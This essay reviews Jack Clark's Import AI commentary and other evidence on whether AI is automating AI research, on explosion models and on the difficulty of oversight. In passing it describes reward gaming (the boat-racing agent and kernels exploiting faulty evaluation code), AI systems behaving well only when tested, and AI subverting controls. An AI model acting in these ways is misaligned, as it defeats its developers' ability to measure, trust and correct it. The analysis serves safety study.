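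OpenAI's PaperBench, which Clark covered in April 2025, is closer to everyday research. An agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, writing the code and running the experiments. The benchmark uses 20 papers from a 2024 conference and divides the work into 8,316 items that a grader can mark separately. OpenAI spent weeks on the items for each paper, writing them with one of its authors.

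The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% across all the papers. OpenAI also had machine-learning PhDs attempt three of the papers. Their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1 on the same three. As in RE-Bench, the model led at first, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours.

Clark suggested in issue 407 that PaperBench could provide a "warning shot" before AI began to improve itself rapidly. He wrote that AI could already help with kernels, synthetic data and the choice of training settings, but that no system could do AI research from end to end. He predicted that AI would score more than 45% by the first quarter of 2026, beating the human score.

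In March 2026, Clark turned to a narrower test, PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains an existing language model further for a new task. In *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026), he asked whether language models could do this on their own and answered "Somewhat", though he found the rate of improvement startling. Progress was clearer where the goal was exact. daily.dev's *Import AI 453*, a summary of a later issue, describes a test by METR and the research group Epoch in which AI rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data. The AI had the original program as a guide to what the new one should do, which a researcher with a new idea lacks.

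### AI in everyday development work

A model can score highly on tests like these and still be little help to programmers who already know the code well. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

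The main tools used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the same generation of models that had done so well in the time-horizon study. The results differed partly because the programmers in the trial already knew where everything was and what their projects required. METR's Joel Becker, in a 2025 talk for the conference series AI Engineer, compared the experts in the horizon study to skilled engineers in their first days in a job. A task that took those experts 50 minutes might take a programmer in the trial much less time, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes time too.

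The trial tested one kind of worker with the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models. But in METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true time saving was likely larger.

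## Why Clark expected faster progress and weaker oversight

Clark expected each generation of AI models to do more of the research behind the next, a larger effect than the one-time speedup from a tool that saves programmers a fifth of their time. He made this case most directly in issue 406, when he discussed Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought, an AI research organization. The report examined a possible *software intelligence explosion*, meaning rapidly accelerating AI progress driven by better algorithms, without more computing hardware.

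### How progress could feed on itself

Better algorithms let a developer train or run an equally good model with less computing power. Eth and Davidson estimated that this software efficiency was doubling roughly every six months, with substantial uncertainty. Each doubling tends to take more research than the last because researchers find the easier improvements first. A laboratory that relies on people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If AI systems did all the research, the same chips could do twice as much research after each doubling.

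Whether that is enough depends on a number called r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. But the AI systems now do research twice as fast, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

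Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The tenth would take about two months at r = 1.2, and more than two years at r = 0.8. A modest error in r can therefore change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown, and r is hard to measure because doing so requires estimates of past research effort and past efficiency.

Eth and Davidson thought that software efficiency might be doubling every few days soon after full automation. At r = 1.2, the feedback loop alone would take about 36 doublings to shorten the doubling time from six months to three days, by which time software would be tens of billions of times more efficient. Reaching that pace soon after automation would require a higher r, or a large initial jump when a company adds a huge number of AI researchers to its human staff. Such a jump is plausible but is a separate assumption.

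### Why AI research might be easy to automate

Clark thought the feedback loop was possible because AI research has several properties that suit automation:

- The work takes place in software, so one experiment can follow another very quickly.
- Developers can run many kinds of experiment side by side, testing new model designs, training settings and mixtures of data.
- People can increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents.
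- The tasks that AI systems can finish were becoming harder and longer, as METR's time horizons showed.

Researchers had used fast software and parallel experiments for years, but agents that could use both were new in 2025. Clark's argument depends mostly on these agents continuing to improve.

Clark's headline called a software explosion likely, but he expected automation to work primarily within the "cone of progress" of current AI research. An agent might find a better setting for a known kind of model without being able to invent a new kind. Past gains in efficiency include a few large ones that came from new ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If AI systems could only refine existing methods, r might be lower for them than the historical record suggests.

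### The limits of chips and judgment

The most serious objection is that research requires running experiments, which need chips, as well as thinking and writing code. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI systems did the human work instantly, the project would still take four weeks. That would be 2.5 times as fast, but adding more AI researchers would not shorten it further.

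One reply is that good researchers need fewer experiments, because they can test an idea on a smaller model or stop a hopeless run early. AI-written kernels and other gains in software efficiency also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since some methods may show their value only in very large models, and small experiments would not reveal it.

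Some evidence on this now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

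In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, considered what this implied for his own model. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so the finding counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. But he still found it very plausible that chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and he wrote that an intelligence explosion was "far from inevitable". Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative and some of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

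Research judgment may be another limit. In issue 455, Clark guessed that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to, since most progress comes from patient engineering. He had some doubt, though, because he could not name a more impressive insight by a machine than a famous, unexpected move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had played against a champion at the board game Go ten years earlier, in 2016. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture six months after that issue makes his doubt look weaker, at least in mathematics.

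### Seven times faster

A second piece of evidence from November 2026 concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for METR. The analysis covered 13 models, with loss measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

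One would expect this curve if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but other causes could also produce it. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), proposed a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power might therefore account for the sudden fall. gw considered this the default explanation but did not claim to have proved it. To rule it out, an outsider would need to know how much computing power went into each model and whether people or AI came up with the improvements.

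Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

That later stage could also explain the speed-up at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train in this way. In a later comment on a thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for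 OpenAI's jump, because agents were still poor. Anthropic's jump might simply be the same improvement, made later.

Davidson reasoned that if the faster progress did not come from AI labour, hiring or computing power, then each unit of research must be yielding more than he had thought. That would point to a higher r, which would strengthen the case for an explosion. The evidence that progress sped up is fairly strong, but the share due to automation remains unclear.

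### Oversight at machine speed

Clark had already given a reason why faster progress would be harder to control. In issue 384, from 2024, he worried that machines act faster than people can review what they do. For example, someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. A hundred agents that each write 50 words a second would produce that much in 24 seconds.

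In issue 406, Clark applied the same worry to AI research. He wrote that if AI systems trained their successors, the only path to governance would be to build AI that could think "at least as fast" as those systems.

"Only" is too strong, because a supervisor can keep control without reading everything. A bank's managers, for example, limit what a trader can risk without approving every trade. Similarly, people could decide what each generation of AI may do and refuse to start the next until they understood the current one. This would require slow human judgment at a few points and let the machines work quickly in between. It works only if developers are willing to wait and the tests they use at those points are informative. Clark's argument is strongest where competition puts developers who wait at a serious disadvantage.

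The measures he reported from Eth and Davidson in the same issue were of this slower kind. They wanted AI companies to measure software progress and disclose it to outsiders, test how much each model could contribute to AI research, and set a threshold for acceleration that the companies would not cross without precautions. Anthropic has since adopted a threshold, defined as progress that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and is plausibly due to automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment of Anthropic, judged that the company had already crossed it.

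Pachocki went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" but saw drawbacks in loss limits. For example, laboratories might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend).

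### The 2025 essay and its critics

Clark put the argument in more personal terms in an October 2025 speech at a conference in Berkeley, which he published in *Import AI 431* as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. But when people turn the light on AI, he said, they find "a real and mysterious creature".

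Clark illustrated the danger with an AI system that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had described in 2016. OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing game. The boat never finished the race. It went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it could score more points by hitting the same targets repeatedly. Clark saw no difference in kind between the boat and a language model trained to satisfy a confusing measure of helpfulness. The kernels that exploited faulty evaluation code support the comparison.

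Clark then said that AI was not yet improving itself, but had become "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". A couple of years earlier it had only made programmers slightly faster, and a couple of years before that it had been useless for AI research. This was a fair summary of the public evidence. More speculatively, he said that a system which was designing its successor and becoming more self-aware would "surely eventually" think about how it wanted to be designed. He then said only that he could not rule out that it would want to do so. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to justify checking whether AI systems develop such a desire.

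Clark's policy requests were modest. He urged AI companies to listen to the public, and he urged the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

Within days, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. He blamed the company for a wave of state legislation that he thought was hurting startups. Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, that the company wanted a federal standard, and that he would be glad to work with Sacks on one.

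Sacks had identified a real mechanism, because a large company can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than a small one can. Clark gave an example of such costs two months later in *Import AI 437* (Clark, 2025). Discussing proposals to label AI systems, he wrote that companies like Ikea had spent thousands of hours complying with European labelling rules, and that most people in AI policy didn't know how expensive compliance is.

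But readers can use published work, some of it by Anthropic's competitors, to settle whether AI systems were improving parts of their successors, and neither man's argument about regulation affects the answer. Clark's interest matters more for claims in the essay that nobody can check yet, such as what goals future systems might have. It also matters for the rules he was asking for, since Anthropic stood to gain or lose from them.

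### Keeping people in the research

Researchers at Meta, a company with different commercial interests, shared much of the worry. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) called self-improving AI "fraught with danger" and instead proposed "co-improvement", in which developers would build AI systems to work well with human researchers, from the first idea to the experiments. They expected this to be safer and more achievable than full self-improvement.

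Clark called this a sensible goal that might be hard to achieve. He suspected that the paper described a world that was desirable but unlikely, though he said only "Perhaps". He didn't explain why, but an obvious reason is that co-improvement is stable as long as people speed up the research more than they slow it down. Once a laboratory could go faster without them, keeping them involved would slow it down, and its competitors might not accept the same delay.

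The same issue had an example of research without people in the loop. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games, had trouble with an unfamiliar crafting menu. A Gemini model set it practice tasks and scored its attempts, and the agent trained on the successes until it could use the menu. A human collaborator could have added little because the task was narrow and another model could score it. People have more to contribute where nobody has yet defined success, so co-improvement may last longer in choosing research directions than in carrying them out.

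### A forecast, and errors that might compound

In issue 455, in May 2026, Clark put the probability that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. He favored the later date because he thought AI research needed some creativity that models had not yet shown in a major way. Part of his evidence was a benchmark in which an agent reproduces a paper's results from its code. The best score had risen from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can further train small language models, the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers.

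These figures show rapid progress in engineering, but Clark said it was unclear how much of the research AI could automate. The 60% is his judgment rather than a calculation. He also wrote that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal a "fundamental deficiency" in current methods, which is hard to reconcile with giving failure a 40% chance. A chip shortage could also delay the event, even if the methods were sound.

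In the same essay, he gave a new reason to worry about oversight. If a method of aligning AI is 99.9% accurate and each generation of AI builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500 (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each generation inherits all the earlier errors uncorrected. If each generation instead added 0.1 percentage points of error and a check then removed a fifth of all the errors present, the total would level off at 0.4 points. Work on synthetic data gives some support for this more hopeful view, since keeping the original data or filtering out mistakes did much to prevent model collapse.

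However, a check can only remove the flaws it detects. Clark warned that AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and might behave well only then. If the checker is an earlier model with the same flaw, it may pass the flaw on every time. Averages are also a poor guide, because one serious error in a powerful system could matter more than thousands of small ones. At one generation every two months, 500 generations would take more than 80 years, so Clark's larger figure is a concern mainly if a software explosion makes the generations very short, which would also leave people less time to check each one.

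Companies could measure whether oversight is keeping up. In 2026 GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, proposed metrics for automated AI research, including the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing power instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the controls on them. Its researchers also noted that AI may add to the work that needs oversight but may also aid that oversight, for instance by helping people review code and experiments. Clark described an early example in issue 455. Agents at Anthropic, given a research direction by a person, found methods that beat a human-designed baseline on a problem in supervising AI systems. The experiment was small, and the methods did not yet carry over to a model in commercial use.
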